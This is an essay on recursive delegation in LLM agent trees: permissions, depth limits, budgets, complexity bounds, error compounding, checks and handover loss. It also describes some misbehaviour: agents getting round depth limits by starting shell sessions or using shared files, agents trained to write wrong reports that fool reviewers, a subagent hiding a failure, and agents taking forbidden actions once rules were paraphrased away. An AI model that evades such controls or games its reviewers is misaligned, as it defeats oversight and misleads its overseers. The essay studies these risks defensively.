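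A simpler approach is to let an agent pass on to its children only permissions it has. If each handover must also drop at least one permission, the tree's depth is limited, so an agent with four permissions can have at most four layers below it. If children can keep every permission, this limit disappears, and a dangerous permission can spread to every agent in the tree.

Current products follow this principle only in part. In Claude Code, a user can restrict a subagent to reading and searching files. But a user can also connect a subagent to outside tools that the main conversation lacks, or let it edit files without asking while the main conversation still asks before each edit. If a background subagent asks to run a command and the user approves it for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies that approval to the whole session, including the main conversation, so a user who means to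 approve the command for one agent at depth 3 may be approving it for all of them.

Codex passes the parent's current settings to each child, including a setting that turns approvals off, even if the child's own definition says otherwise. In OpenClaw, every agent can fall back on a shared set of login credentials, and no setting prevents this. OpenClaw is stricter with private memory. Before a child can use it, OpenClaw checks every link from the child back to the root conversation, and a reset anywhere in that chain ends the child's access.

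What each agent can access probably matters more for serious harm than whether the depth limit is 3 or 5. A tree of depth 1 in which every agent has the payments password is more dangerous than a tree of depth 5 in which only the root has it.

### Controlling the size of the tree

A delegation budget limits how many further agents each agent may create, either directly or through its children. Suppose the root of the audit has a budget of 39. It starts three agents and divides the remaining 36 among them, so each gets 12. Each of these starts three more and gives each a budget of three. Once those budgets are used, the result is the full tree of depth 3, with 40 agents. A branch could instead use its 12 on a single chain, if the task needed one.

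Unlike a plain cap of 40 agents, a divided budget reserves a share for each branch, but the root agent has to guess the shares in advance. If the upload code turns out to be short, its agent may not need its 12 agent slots, while the payments agent could have used 20. The scaffold could let agents return unused slots, though the payments agent might have finished by then.

The budget also limits harm regardless of the tree's shape. If each agent's risk is at most 0.1%, a tree of 40 agents has a risk of at most 4%. A depth limit bounds this risk only if the number of children per agent is also limited.

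Anthropic's cap of 200 subagents per session was a simple budget of this kind, undivided between branches, and it lasted three weeks. A runaway loop and a long session doing useful work can both reach the cap, so the number of agents is not enough to tell them apart. Raising the cap would help the long session but would also let the loop run longer.

Lossless Context Management, the system described in *LCM*, stops the loop by forbidding any agent from passing on its whole task. Claude Code's 7 July change addresses the same failure but only makes such handovers less likely.

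The *LCM* rule allows useful deep trees, so it should reduce capability less than a depth limit does, but it does not keep the tree small. If each agent gives 90% of its task to each of two children, their work overlaps heavily, yet every handover satisfies the rule. After ten layers, the lowest layer has 1,024 agents, each responsible for about 35% of the original task.

A stricter version could require each child to receive at most half of its parent's task. Ten layers down, an agent in the audit would have at most about 4,100 of the original 4.2 million tokens of code. It is easy to check that a folder of code has been halved, but much less clear what counts as half of "find out whether anyone can make a payment without permission". For tasks like that, the scaffold would have to rely on a model's judgement that the new task is smaller, and that same model may have proposed the handover.

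The rule also does not limit what agents may do. A subagent that receives a tiny part of the audit and the password to the payments database can do as much damage as the root agent. A developer who adopts the rule to prevent loops still needs permissions or a risk budget to prevent harm.

### Agents outside the tree

All these limits on the tree's size work only if the scaffold knows which agents belong to the tree. An agent with access to a command line may be able to start another agent without using the delegation tool. Claude Code, for example, can run as a shell command inside one of its own sessions. If the new run counts as a separate session, its depth count starts again at 0, and an agent at the limit could get three more layers. A developer can prevent this by blocking the command, but then the protection comes from the permissions, not the depth limit.

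Agents can also influence each other without a parent-child relationship. Since August, separate Claude Code sessions have been able to send each other messages, even on different computers. A message from another session does not carry the user's authority, and in auto mode the classifier reviews messages before they go out. In the desktop app, a session can send 20 messages to the user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type again. In November, Anthropic raised this limit from 10.

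These controls cover only the channels the developer knows about. If agents find another, such as a file they can all write to, a depth limit does not stop them from using it.

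## What extra depth lets a bounded model compute

Permissions and budgets can contain a tree of agents without capping its depth, so the value of a shallow limit depends partly on how much capability it removes. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues answer part of this question using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. They prove what a model with a limited context can compute at different recursion depths. By this measure, one, three and five layers are equally powerful, but unlimited depth is far more powerful.

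### A stack of contexts

In the recursive setup, each call opens a fresh context and each return closes it, so the open contexts form a stack, with the root agent's context at the bottom and the running agent's on top. The model reads only the top context, and the scaffold can keep the paused ones on disk.

Suppose at some point in the security audit, the root has 6,000 tokens in its context, the payments agent has 40,000, and the refunds agent, which is running, has 90,000. Yang and colleagues call the longest single context the local space, here 90,000 tokens, and the total across the stack the global space, here 136,000. If the login agent has already returned, only its answer remains, stored in the root's context.

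The context window limits local space but not global space. For practical agents, *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) similarly says that the peak length of any one context matters for a model's reasoning, not the total length of all of them. The drawback is repetition, because each subagent needs background that its parent has already read.

The recursive model runs one child at a time. Running siblings in parallel would save time but would not change their answers, since none has access to another's work. So what the tree can compute depends on its depth and context size, not on how many agents run at once.

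### The three results

Let S be the largest context allowed, in tokens, and assume that the input fits into it.

| Recursion depth | What the model can solve | If S is polynomial in the input length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything that takes about S steps, and nothing that needs more than about S² | P |
| Any fixed number from 1 up | Anything that fits in memory proportional to S | PSPACE |
| Unlimited | Anything that takes time exponential in S | EXPTIME |

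"Polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. The three classes are:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route between two places.
- PSPACE contains the problems that it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class also comes up in the theory of debate.
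- EXPTIME contains the problems that it can solve in exponential time, which means 2^n steps, or 2 to the power of some other polynomial in n.

Each class includes the one before it. A computer can write only a fixed amount of memory per step, so a computation that runs in polynomial time uses at most polynomial memory, and P lies inside PSPACE. A computer with M bits of memory has about 2^M possible states, and it loops forever if it returns to an earlier one. Any run that finishes must therefore do so within about 2^M steps, so PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME.

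At depth 0, the model writes every step into its context and erases nothing, so a context of S tokens holds at most S steps. An agent that can reuse its context is limited by how much it has to remember at once, not by how long it has been working. For example, counting to a trillion takes only forty binary digits if each number overwrites the last, but a trillion lines if every number is kept.

### Why a few layers match a good note-taker

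An agent can reuse its context without subagents by erasing finished reasoning and keeping only what it still needs. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) proved that a single agent working this way can carry out any computation of T steps that fits in memory S. It generates a number of tokens proportional to T, and its context never exceeds a fixed multiple of S.

The agent has to choose when to summarise. If it rewrote its notes after every step, it would spend most of its time copying. In the proof, it waits until its text is more than twice as long as the summary would be. The new work before each rewrite is then comparable to the work of the rewrite itself, so rewriting increases the total work by only a constant factor.

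One layer of recursion can do the same thing. In the construction by Yang and colleagues, the root does little more than pass tasks from one child to the next. It starts a child, which works until its notes reach a set length and then returns a summary worded as a new task. The root gives this task to a fresh child, which continues the work. This can happen a billion times with no more than two contexts open at once, because each child closes before the next one starts.

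The construction relies on the root discarding each summary after passing it on. If the root kept every task message it had sent, as parent agents in real products may do, its context would eventually fill up, and it would need to summarise too.

More layers add little because the whole stack is still small. At depth d, at most d + 1 contexts are open at once, so together they hold at most (d + 1) × S tokens. A single agent with that much room could copy the stack into its notes and work through the tree one branch at a time. For any fixed d, (d + 1) × S is a constant multiple of S, and constant factors don't matter in complexity theory.

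Yang and colleagues show that a cleverer scaffold does not remove this limit. Their bound still holds for scaffolds with loops, tools and several different models, as long as the tools stay within matching limits on time and memory. They also prove that no method of managing a single context can do better than summarising.

### A game tree under a depth limit

A simple game shows what each context contains. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A pile is winning for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent with a losing pile.

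The root has to decide whether four stones is a winning pile. It tries taking one stone and calls a child to evaluate a pile of three. That child calls another for a pile of two, and so on down to zero, where the player to move has already lost. Five contexts are now open, each containing one pile size, the move under consideration and the results of any moves already tried.

The agents then pass their answers back up. A pile of one or two stones is winning, because the player can take them all. A pile of three is losing, because either move leaves the opponent a winning pile. The root can therefore win by taking one stone. The search uses eight agents, counting the root, and none has to track more than one pile.

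With a depth limit of 1, the root can still delegate a pile of three to a child, but the child has to do the rest of the search in its own context. This takes seven entries if the child keeps everything it writes, because it reaches some piles more than once, but no more than four at a time if it erases each branch after finishing it.

The difference grows with the length of the game. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, with two options at each move, and describing a board takes 100 tokens. A full record of the search contains 2^41 − 1 boards, or about 2.2 trillion. An agent that erases finished branches needs only the boards on the current line of play, which is 41 boards or 4,100 tokens. Several layers of agents can divide that line among them, each searching one stretch and calling a child where its stretch ends. Leaving out the task messages, the contexts then look like this:

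| Depth limit | Open contexts, at most | Boards in the fullest context | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 41 | 4,100 |
| 1 | 2 | 21 | 2,100 |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 700 |
| 40 | 41 | 1 | 100 |

Erasing finished branches shrinks the context by a factor of more than 50 billion, and going from one layer to five shrinks it by another factor of three.

In *PENCIL*, Yang and colleagues tested erasing finished branches on logic formulas that work like a game, where one side chooses some of the values and an opponent chooses the others. With ten variables, erasing cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649.

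### Where unlimited depth pulls ahead

In some games, even the current line of play is too long to write down. Captures in Go free up points, so a game on a large enough board could in principle last exponentially many moves. An agent that erases finished branches would still run out of room, but one with unlimited recursion would not, because each context holds one board and the stack holds the line of play. Go on boards of any size is among the hardest problems in EXPTIME.

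One of the two proofs for unlimited depth in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* uses a 1981 theorem by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer. The theorem implies that any problem solvable in time exponential in S can be turned into a game whose positions take only about S symbols to write down. The recursive model then searches the game tree.

In the other proof, agents reconstruct a computer's run without any of them holding the computer's whole memory. Suppose an agent must find what is in memory cell 7 after step 1,000. It first asks a child which cell the computer was working on after step 999. If it was a different cell, step 1,000 did not change cell 7, and the agent asks what cell 7 contained after step 999. If it was cell 7, the agent asks what the computer read there and what state the computer was in, and works out what it wrote. Each agent's context needs to hold only the input,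 a step number, a cell number and a few short answers. A step number as large as 2^S has only about S binary digits, so an agent with a short context can ask about a very long run.

In both proofs, the stack serves as the memory. Exponentially many small contexts form an exponentially large store, which the model reads one piece at a time. But the proofs require extreme amounts of depth and computation. Replaying a trillion steps can take about a trillion layers. Many calls also repeat the same questions, and Yang and colleagues' bound on the number of calls grows as 4^t for a run of t steps. For 20 steps, the bound is about a trillion calls, even though there are fewer than 1,000 different questions.

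A shared table of answers would remove this repetition and cut the running time from doubly exponential to exponential. It would also remove most of the need for depth, because a single agent could fill in the table from the first step onwards, using the entries for one step to work out the next. The basic recursive model has no such table, but real agents can write files and run programs that have their own memory. Deep recursion may therefore give them a much smaller theoretical advantage than it gives agents that cannot store anything outside their contexts.

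### What follows for limits of one, three and five

Systems with the products' default limits of one, three and five layers all fall in the same complexity class as a single agent that summarises well, so the theorems don't show any difference in capability between them.

The extra layers can still be useful. Complexity classes describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they treat a context three times as long as the same resource, but the difference matters to a developer. With GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, two full contexts hold 544,000 tokens, four hold about 1.1 million and six hold about 1.6 million. For a particular codebase, the added space could determine whether the agents can keep everything they need, though experiments would have to show whether it does.

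Limits far above five don't change the class either. By the same count of open contexts, a tree of 100 layers needs at most 101 times the memory of one context. Even if the depth grows with the size of the problem, or with its square, the tree needs only polynomial memory as long as each context has polynomial length, so it stays within PSPACE. The 99 rounds of amplification considered earlier also stay within this bound, but HCH can go beyond it because it has no depth limit.

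Problems that only unlimited depth can solve take too long to be practical. An algorithm that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30 steps for an input of length 100. A product therefore loses very little by being unable to solve such problems.

Deep recursion could in principle help with more manageable problems as well. Some computations take only n³ steps but need n² cells of memory, too many for a context of length n. Replaying the computation recursively would keep every context close to the length of the input. But the repeated calls would make the computation infeasible unless answers were stored, and if they were stored, a single agent could do it.

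### What the theorems leave out

The theorems assume that the input fits into a context, but the audit's 4.2 million tokens of code do not. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion cannot make a context shorter than the text a call has to read, and that it helps only if the model has the relevant text in its context or can fetch it. The results therefore don't cover one of the most common reasons for using subagents, which is having too much material for one agent to read.

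The proofs also assume that the model never makes a mistake. A model that erred once in a billion steps would make about a thousand errors in a run of a trillion steps. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in subtasks may build up as recursion gets deeper, though they note that returning from a subtask at least discards its faulty reasoning along with the rest of its text.

This assumption matters most for the claim that summarising is as good as a few layers of recursion. In theory, a summary keeps exactly what the agent will need later. A real agent has to guess what that is, and it might drop the weak login check from its notes long before it reaches the payments code. It may also lose something each time it rewrites those notes. In a nested tree, the parent's notes stay as they are while a child works. A tree of depth 3 could therefore do better than a single summarising agent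 even though both are in the same class, but it could do worse if its agents leave too much out of their reports.

The theorems show that suitable weights exist for each problem, not that training will find them. Yang and colleagues did get small models to learn recursion on logic puzzles and Go, but they trained the models on worked examples from exact solvers.

Separate contexts may also make a method easier to learn, which the complexity classes do not capture. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared recursion with writing all the work into one long transcript. They proved that a model reading the full transcript can imitate the recursive one with only a few extra layers, and recursion helped little on problems like those in training. As problems grew longer, the full-transcript model failed much sooner than the recursive one.

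The reason is that a full transcript lets the model learn shortcuts. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to double a number, square the result and add 1. If an intermediate result equals the final answer throughout the training data, the model can learn to copy it without doing the last step. A fresh context hides numbers that the subtask does not need, so the model has to learn the actual rule. A depth limit of 1 keeps some of this benefit, but agents at the limit have to do all their remaining subtasks in one context, where the shortcuts are visible again.

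### Whether the classes really differ

The three results don't depend on any open conjecture, but the differences between them matter only if P, PSPACE and EXPTIME are distinct. AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in 2026, so this needs checking against recent results.

If P equalled PSPACE, summarising would add nothing to a plain transcript of polynomial length. P would also equal NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, because NP lies between P and PSPACE. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, 2026) still described P versus NP as open on 3 December, so nobody has proved that P equals PSPACE.

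In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explains that the new algorithm is faster than every bound of the form 2^(cn) but still far from polynomial. The depth theorems do not use the hypothesis, but Yang and colleagues relied on it in *PENCIL* for a side remark that a plain transcript needs exponential length to solve such problems. That remark is now unsupported, although if P ≠ NP, the length must still grow faster than any polynomial. The practical effect is probably small, since Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, expects the new algorithm never to beat the standard solvers.

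Mathematicians proved in the 1960s that exponential time (EXPTIME) solves problems that polynomial time (P) cannot, so unlimited recursion is more powerful than a plain transcript of polynomial length. No one has proved whether that gain comes from being able to erase, from unlimited depth or from both, but most researchers expect both. If PSPACE turned out to equal EXPTIME, a single agent that summarised perfectly could solve everything that unlimited recursion can, though it might need a much longer context.

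## How errors grow with depth, and when checks stop them

The depth theorems assume that agents never make mistakes. Real agents do, and each extra layer adds more agents that can make them. Whether this is a reason to keep trees shallow depends largely on how often checks catch mistakes before they reach the root.

### The product law

Take the security audit with three subtasks per agent. Let p be the chance that an agent does its own part correctly when its children's reports are correct. If the final answer is right only when all N agents are right, and their errors are independent, the chances multiply and the audit succeeds with probability p^N. For p = 0.99:

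| Depth | Agents | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% |
| 2 | 13 | 88% |
| 3 | 40 | 67% |
| 4 | 121 | 30% |

To reach 90% at depth 4, each agent could fail only about once in 1,150 tasks.

The number of agents grows exponentially with depth, and the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of agents. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) therefore calls the decay doubly exponential. The decay is very fast with weaker agents. If the lowest agents are right 55% of the time and the agents that merge reports 90% of the time, a tree with three subtasks per agent succeeds 15% of the time at depth 1, 0.3% at depth 2 and less than once in ten million runs at depth 3.

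Under this law, a run fails if even one agent errs. That standard suits a question such as "is it impossible to make a payment without permission?", where one missed flaw makes the answer false. It is less suitable when the audit is meant to produce a list of flaws. At depth 4, all 81 of the lowest agents are right in only 44% of audits, but on average about 80 of them are right, so the company still learns most of what it wanted to know.

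If errors cluster in the same runs, more runs have none, so this kind of dependence raises the chance of success. For 40 agents with p = 0.99, the chance of success is between 60% and 99% whatever the pattern of dependence, and the product law gives 67%, near the bottom of this range.

### One agent doing the same work

If each of the 121 agents takes ten steps with a 0.1% chance of error per step, all 1,210 steps go right about 30% of the time. A single agent that takes all 1,210 steps at the same error rate has the same chance of getting them all right. A tree is less reliable than a single agent only if it needs more steps, makes more errors per step or catches fewer of them.

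Recursive decomposition adds steps. In the tree of depth 4, 40 agents do nothing but split tasks and merge reports. A single agent that worked through the 81 lowest pieces itself, with the same 1% error rate per piece, would succeed 44% of the time, compared with 30% for the tree. But its context would fill as it worked, and models get worse as that happens. If fresh contexts cut the error rate per agent in the tree from 1% to 0.67%, the tree would also succeed 44% of the time.

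Nesting may also raise a single agent's error rate. He (2026), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, trained small GPT-2 models to evaluate logical expressions with up to five operators, then tested them on larger ones. Accuracy fell steeply as the nesting got deeper (an average correlation of −0.92) but hardly depended on the number of operators (−0.21). These models were tiny by current standards and had to answer in one pass, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about today's agents. But the result does suggest that p may differ between a nested problem and a long one. The paper's remedy was a kind of decomposition, in which a loop finds the parts that are ready to evaluate and replaces them with their values.

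The product law also assumes that nobody ever repairs an error. Sceptics of language models have long used the same formula to argue that long outputs must go wrong. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the algebra is sound but assumes that errors are independent, permanent and equally likely at every step. If an agent instead has a 1% chance per step of going off track, and a 10% chance per step of noticing and recovering once it has, then in the long run it is on track 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91% of the time, however long the task. Without recovery, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error would be about 4 in 100,000. Miranda proposes fitting both models to real systems that have a strict checker, such as a program that verifies proofs.

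Without such a checker, errors may well go unrepaired. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even the strongest models tested as of April corrupted a quarter of a document's content on average. The errors were rare but severe and built up unnoticed. Giving the models tools did not help.

A tree makes some errors harder to repair. A child returns only its answer, so if the answer seems wrong, the parent cannot look for the faulty step and has to rerun the subtask. A single agent can reread its own work as long as that work is still in its context. But a new child starts without the faulty reasoning, which a single agent may accept again when it rereads its work.

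### What a check adds

If 900 of 1,000 subagent reports are right, then p = 0.9 and the odds of a report being right are 9 to 1. Suppose a second model reviews them all, accepting a right report with probability β = 0.95 and a wrong one with probability α = 0.1. It passes 855 right reports and 10 wrong ones. The odds among accepted reports are 85.5 to 1, so the review multiplies the odds by β/α = 9.5.

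This is Bayes' rule, and Aksu calls this form of it the verification odds law. The law describes accepted reports only. An agent whose report fails the check has to try again until one passes. If a second check makes its mistakes independently of the first, it multiplies the odds by 9.5 again. For the whole audit tree, with p = 0.9 at every node, the results are:

| Checks per agent | Each accepted report is right | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
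|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 66% | 25% | 1.5% | 0.0003% |
| 1 | 98.8% | 95% | 86% | 63% | 24% |
| 2 | 99.88% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 86% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98% |

With three checks, a tree of 121 mediocre agents is more reliable than an unchecked tree of four excellent ones. About 77% of reports pass all three checks, so each agent needs 1.3 attempts on average. If every attempt goes through every check, the audit takes about 630 model calls instead of 121.

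On these assumptions, extra depth requires few extra checks. One more layer roughly triples the number of agents, so each agent has to be three times less likely to err for the tree to stay equally reliable. One more check per agent makes each agent 9.5 times less likely to err, which is enough to offset about two more layers. At depth 10, the tree has 88,573 agents, and six checks per agent are enough for a success rate above 98%. The number of checks still has to grow with depth, because with any fixed number, reliability falls towards zero as the tree gets deeper.

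### The threshold

A check is useless when β equals α. A reviewer that approves 95% of right reports and 95% of wrong ones leaves the odds at 9 to 1, as do ten such reviewers. They only make agents redo work at random. If β is below α, the reviewer is informative because the scaffold could reverse its verdicts.

In theory, any ratio above 1 supports a tree of any depth, as long as each new check adds independent evidence. But weak checks can be impractical. With β = 0.95 and α = 0.8, it takes 14 independent checks to match the single check above, and more than half of all correct reports would fail at least one of them.

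In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine out of unreliable parts by using redundancy and correcting errors along the way. This works only if the parts are reliable enough. Below that threshold, the correcting parts add errors as fast as they remove them. Aksu's result extends this idea to task trees, with β/α as the measure of quality.

Majority voting on a yes-or-no question also has a threshold, because adding votes helps only if each copy is right more than half the time. When copies are right only slightly more than half the time, voting takes many calls. Aksu estimates that going from 55% to 99.9% accuracy takes about 1,400 votes, whereas five checks with a ratio of 4 need a few dozen calls, counting repeated attempts. The advantage of voting is that nobody has to build a separate check.

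### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

The MAKER system used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, the chance of a perfect run without correction would be about 10^−456.

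For each move, MAKER collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If there is only one possible wrong answer, requiring a lead of k votes raises the right answer's odds to the power k. With odds of 999 to 1 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the whole run should succeed 99.9% of the time. MAKER made all the moves without a mistake. By the same formula, the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

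Voting was affordable because each call decided a single move. Two long answers rarely agree in every detail, so larger subtasks need many more samples before one answer takes a clear lead. At an error rate of 1% per move, the researchers' cost formula implies that voting on blocks of 1,000 moves would cost over 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves, which is an argument for splitting tasks finely.

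The run doesn't support deep recursion, however. The prompt gave the model the exact rule for each move: alternate between moving the smallest disk clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. No agent had to decide how to split the puzzle. The scaffold started every call, so the run was a long chain with no recursion depth, and a depth limit would not have affected it. An agent with a command line could also have solved the puzzle with a short program. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the puzzle to test execution, not insight.

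A smaller trial of theirs was closer to a real task tree. GPT-4.1 mini multiplied large numbers by repeatedly splitting each problem into two simpler ones plus a rule for combining the results. Copies of the model voted on both the splits and the answers. With the splitting depth fixed at 5, adding votes raised the success rate to 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% for pairs of six-digit numbers.

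### Copies that make the same mistake

Even in the Hanoi run, errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run. The count was well above that when MAKER kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. It fell when MAKER discarded such answers, apparently because rambling and broken formatting are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. One move still needed 18 votes. In the sample wrong answers for that move, the model reads one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and so moves disk 13 instead of disk 2.

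Aksu calculates how shared errors limit voting. If the correlation between any two voters is 0.1, a thousand voters give a result about as steady as ten independent ones would. More seriously, some inputs may mislead most copies of the model at once. Suppose 2% of the functions in the audited code have misleading names, and each copy misjudges these functions 80% of the time. Adding votes then makes the wrong verdict on them more certain, and no number of votes gets the error rate below 2%. The chance of getting 121 such judgements all right is at most 9%.

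Checks become less effective in the same way if the reviewer is a copy of the model that did the work, or if two reviewers are copies of each other. In the table above, two checks per agent give the tree of depth 4 an 86% chance of success, assuming the second check passes only 10% of the wrong reports that got past the first. If it passes half of them, because it tends to overlook the same things, the chance is 48%. If it passes all of them, the chance is 24%, the same as with one check. A developer who measures each reviewer's α separately would see 10% in all three cases, so they also need to measure how often wrong reports pass both checks.

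Training can weaken a check further. If developers reward agents for getting reports past a reviewer, the agents may learn to write wrong reports that look right, which pushes α up towards β. A proof checker resists this because it accepts only valid proofs, however the agent found them. A model that judges whether a report seems plausible may accept more wrong reports after training, so an α measured beforehand may be far too low.

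### Mistakes in the split

The calculations so far assume the agents divide the task correctly. If they leave out a question, such as how the weak login check affects the payment code, checks on reports do not help with it.

If the root leaves out something essential in one run out of five, the success rate cannot exceed 80%, however many checks each report goes through. Deeper trees also have more splits to get wrong. The tree of depth 4 has 40, and if each is right 99% of the time, all 40 are right in 67% of runs.

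A reviewer can check how a task was split, as the voters did in the multiplication trial, where simple arithmetic shows whether the parts make up the whole. In the audit, the reviewer would have to notice a missing question, and a copy of the model that failed to think of the question is unlikely to notice that it is missing. Some flaws are also spread over so many steps that no single step looks wrong, a problem for debate known as obfuscated arguments.

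### What gets lost between agents

Every layer adds handovers that a single agent would not need. Recent experiments suggest that strong models copy information well but are much worse at deciding what to keep.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) measured how well models preserve facts when they repeatedly rewrite a message. Each test began with a message containing twelve facts, such as who was responsible for what, by when, and what was forbidden. A model rewrote the message six times in a row, with each call seeing only the latest version. A strong model preserved at least 97% of the facts in every format. When told to keep all names and numbers word for word, it preserved all of them. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved between 61% and 82%.

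Zeng also replaced a name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains. Three rewrites later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. This is unsurprising, since nothing else in the message contradicted it. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an error planted in the first agent's instructions also spread along a chain of agents one step at a time. An error that looks consistent with its context will pass through any number of layers unless some agent checks it against the source.

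But agents in a task tree usually merge, select and judge rather than just copy. Zeng mentions another study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and attributes such collapses to weak models or to stages that transform the content.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules that agents had to work out for themselves. In one condition, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The notes were long enough in principle, because a 300-character statement of the rules let even the weakest model win almost every time. All six models still learned less in the chain of agents, which got about as far after eight rounds as the single agent had after four.

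To find the cause, Liu let each agent read the complete record of earlier games before writing its note, while the next player still received only 300 characters. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. Most of the loss therefore came from summarising earlier summaries, not from the notes being short. Handing the work to a new agent caused no loss if that agent received the full record. Telling the agents to record their evidence or keep a structured list made little difference.

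Reports moving up a deep tree go through the same process as Liu's chains, which ran through time. In the depth-4 audit, the agents at depths 3, 2 and 1 each condense what they receive, so the root reads material that has been summarized three times. In a depth-1 audit, it reads first-hand reports. A clue is most likely to disappear if it means something only alongside a clue from another branch, because the agents in between have no reason to keep it. Liu's remedy would be to let the root consult the original reports. Reading all 81 would lose much of the benefit of the middle layers, but the scaffold could save them as files for the root to open when something looks important.

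Instructions can lose force even when part of their wording survives. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model office tasks with an unmet condition, such as a missing security approval for a document someone wanted to send out. The model identified the problem. Another agent then wrote a handover, and a last agent chose an action without seeing the original policy. In one example, the handover mentioned the approval but called it a formality, and the last agent asked to send the document.

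After repeated compression, 97.2% of handovers no longer presented the condition as binding, and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When the researchers passed the condition on directly, it always survived. These failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, since a single model response simulated the whole series of compressions. In a more informative test, the researchers added a full statement of the condition back to 64 handovers, nearly all of them damaged. The statement covered what must not happen, what is missing, who can approve it and what to do meanwhile. This cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero.

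Telling the last agent to check for authorisation worked almost as well, with a forbidden-action rate of 1.6%, but left the handovers as damaged as before. A developer who tests only final actions could therefore miss the damage until an agent further down runs without that reminder. For the audit, it is safest for the scaffold to copy a rule such as "don't touch the live database" into every task message, so that the rule never depends on an agent's paraphrase.

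The same applies to the task itself. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) found that fixed sequences of model calls lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy when one call passed its output to the next. Normally, only the first call in a sequence received the original problem. The study compared instructions to pass on just the quantities and the question with instructions to include every stated relationship between them. It also tried repeating the original problem in later calls. Yang and colleagues' option of placing the root task before every subtask serves the same purpose, but takes up some room in each context.

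Agents also need to report their failures. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a subagent could not open a World Bank page because the site blocks automated visitors. It did not tell its parent, which kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. If an audit agent cannot open a folder and reports only that it found no flaws, a reviewer who reads just the report will not know that the folder went unchecked.

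### Measured error amplification

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. Teams and single agents had equal computing budgets. The paper reports that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while teams with an orchestrator that reviews the others' work amplify them 4.4 times.

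These numbers are estimates, based on the text of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The single agents failed 53% of tasks on average, so a team could fail at most 1.9 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes the 17.2 alongside a proof that n agents with independent errors can fail at most n times as often as one. That limit also rules out 17 times as many wrong answers for teams of up to four agents, the size in Kim and colleagues' main analysis.

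For actual failures, Kim and colleagues put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Average success rates followed a similar pattern, at 46.6% for single agents, 37.0% for independent teams and 46.3% for teams with an orchestrator. The independent teams combined their answers without comparing them, so their lower success rate than orchestrated teams suggests that checking matters. However, an orchestrator also plans and assigns the work, which could also explain the difference. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification figure by itself did not significantly predict success.

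The type of task made a much larger difference. Teams with an orchestrator did 81% better than single agents on financial analysis, where separate agents could study news, company filings and operations in parallel. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones may coordinate better. No team was more than one layer deep, so the study measures how much adding one layer of agents can hurt performance, but not how that loss grows with more layers.

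## Prompted agents at different depth limits

A few experiments keep the model the same but vary the depth limit, going beyond the single layer that Kim and colleagues tested. The models had no special training in delegation and relied on their prompts to decide when to split a task. A second layer lowered accuracy in three of these experiments, while deeper decomposition raised it in two others.

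### Up to three layers and six agents

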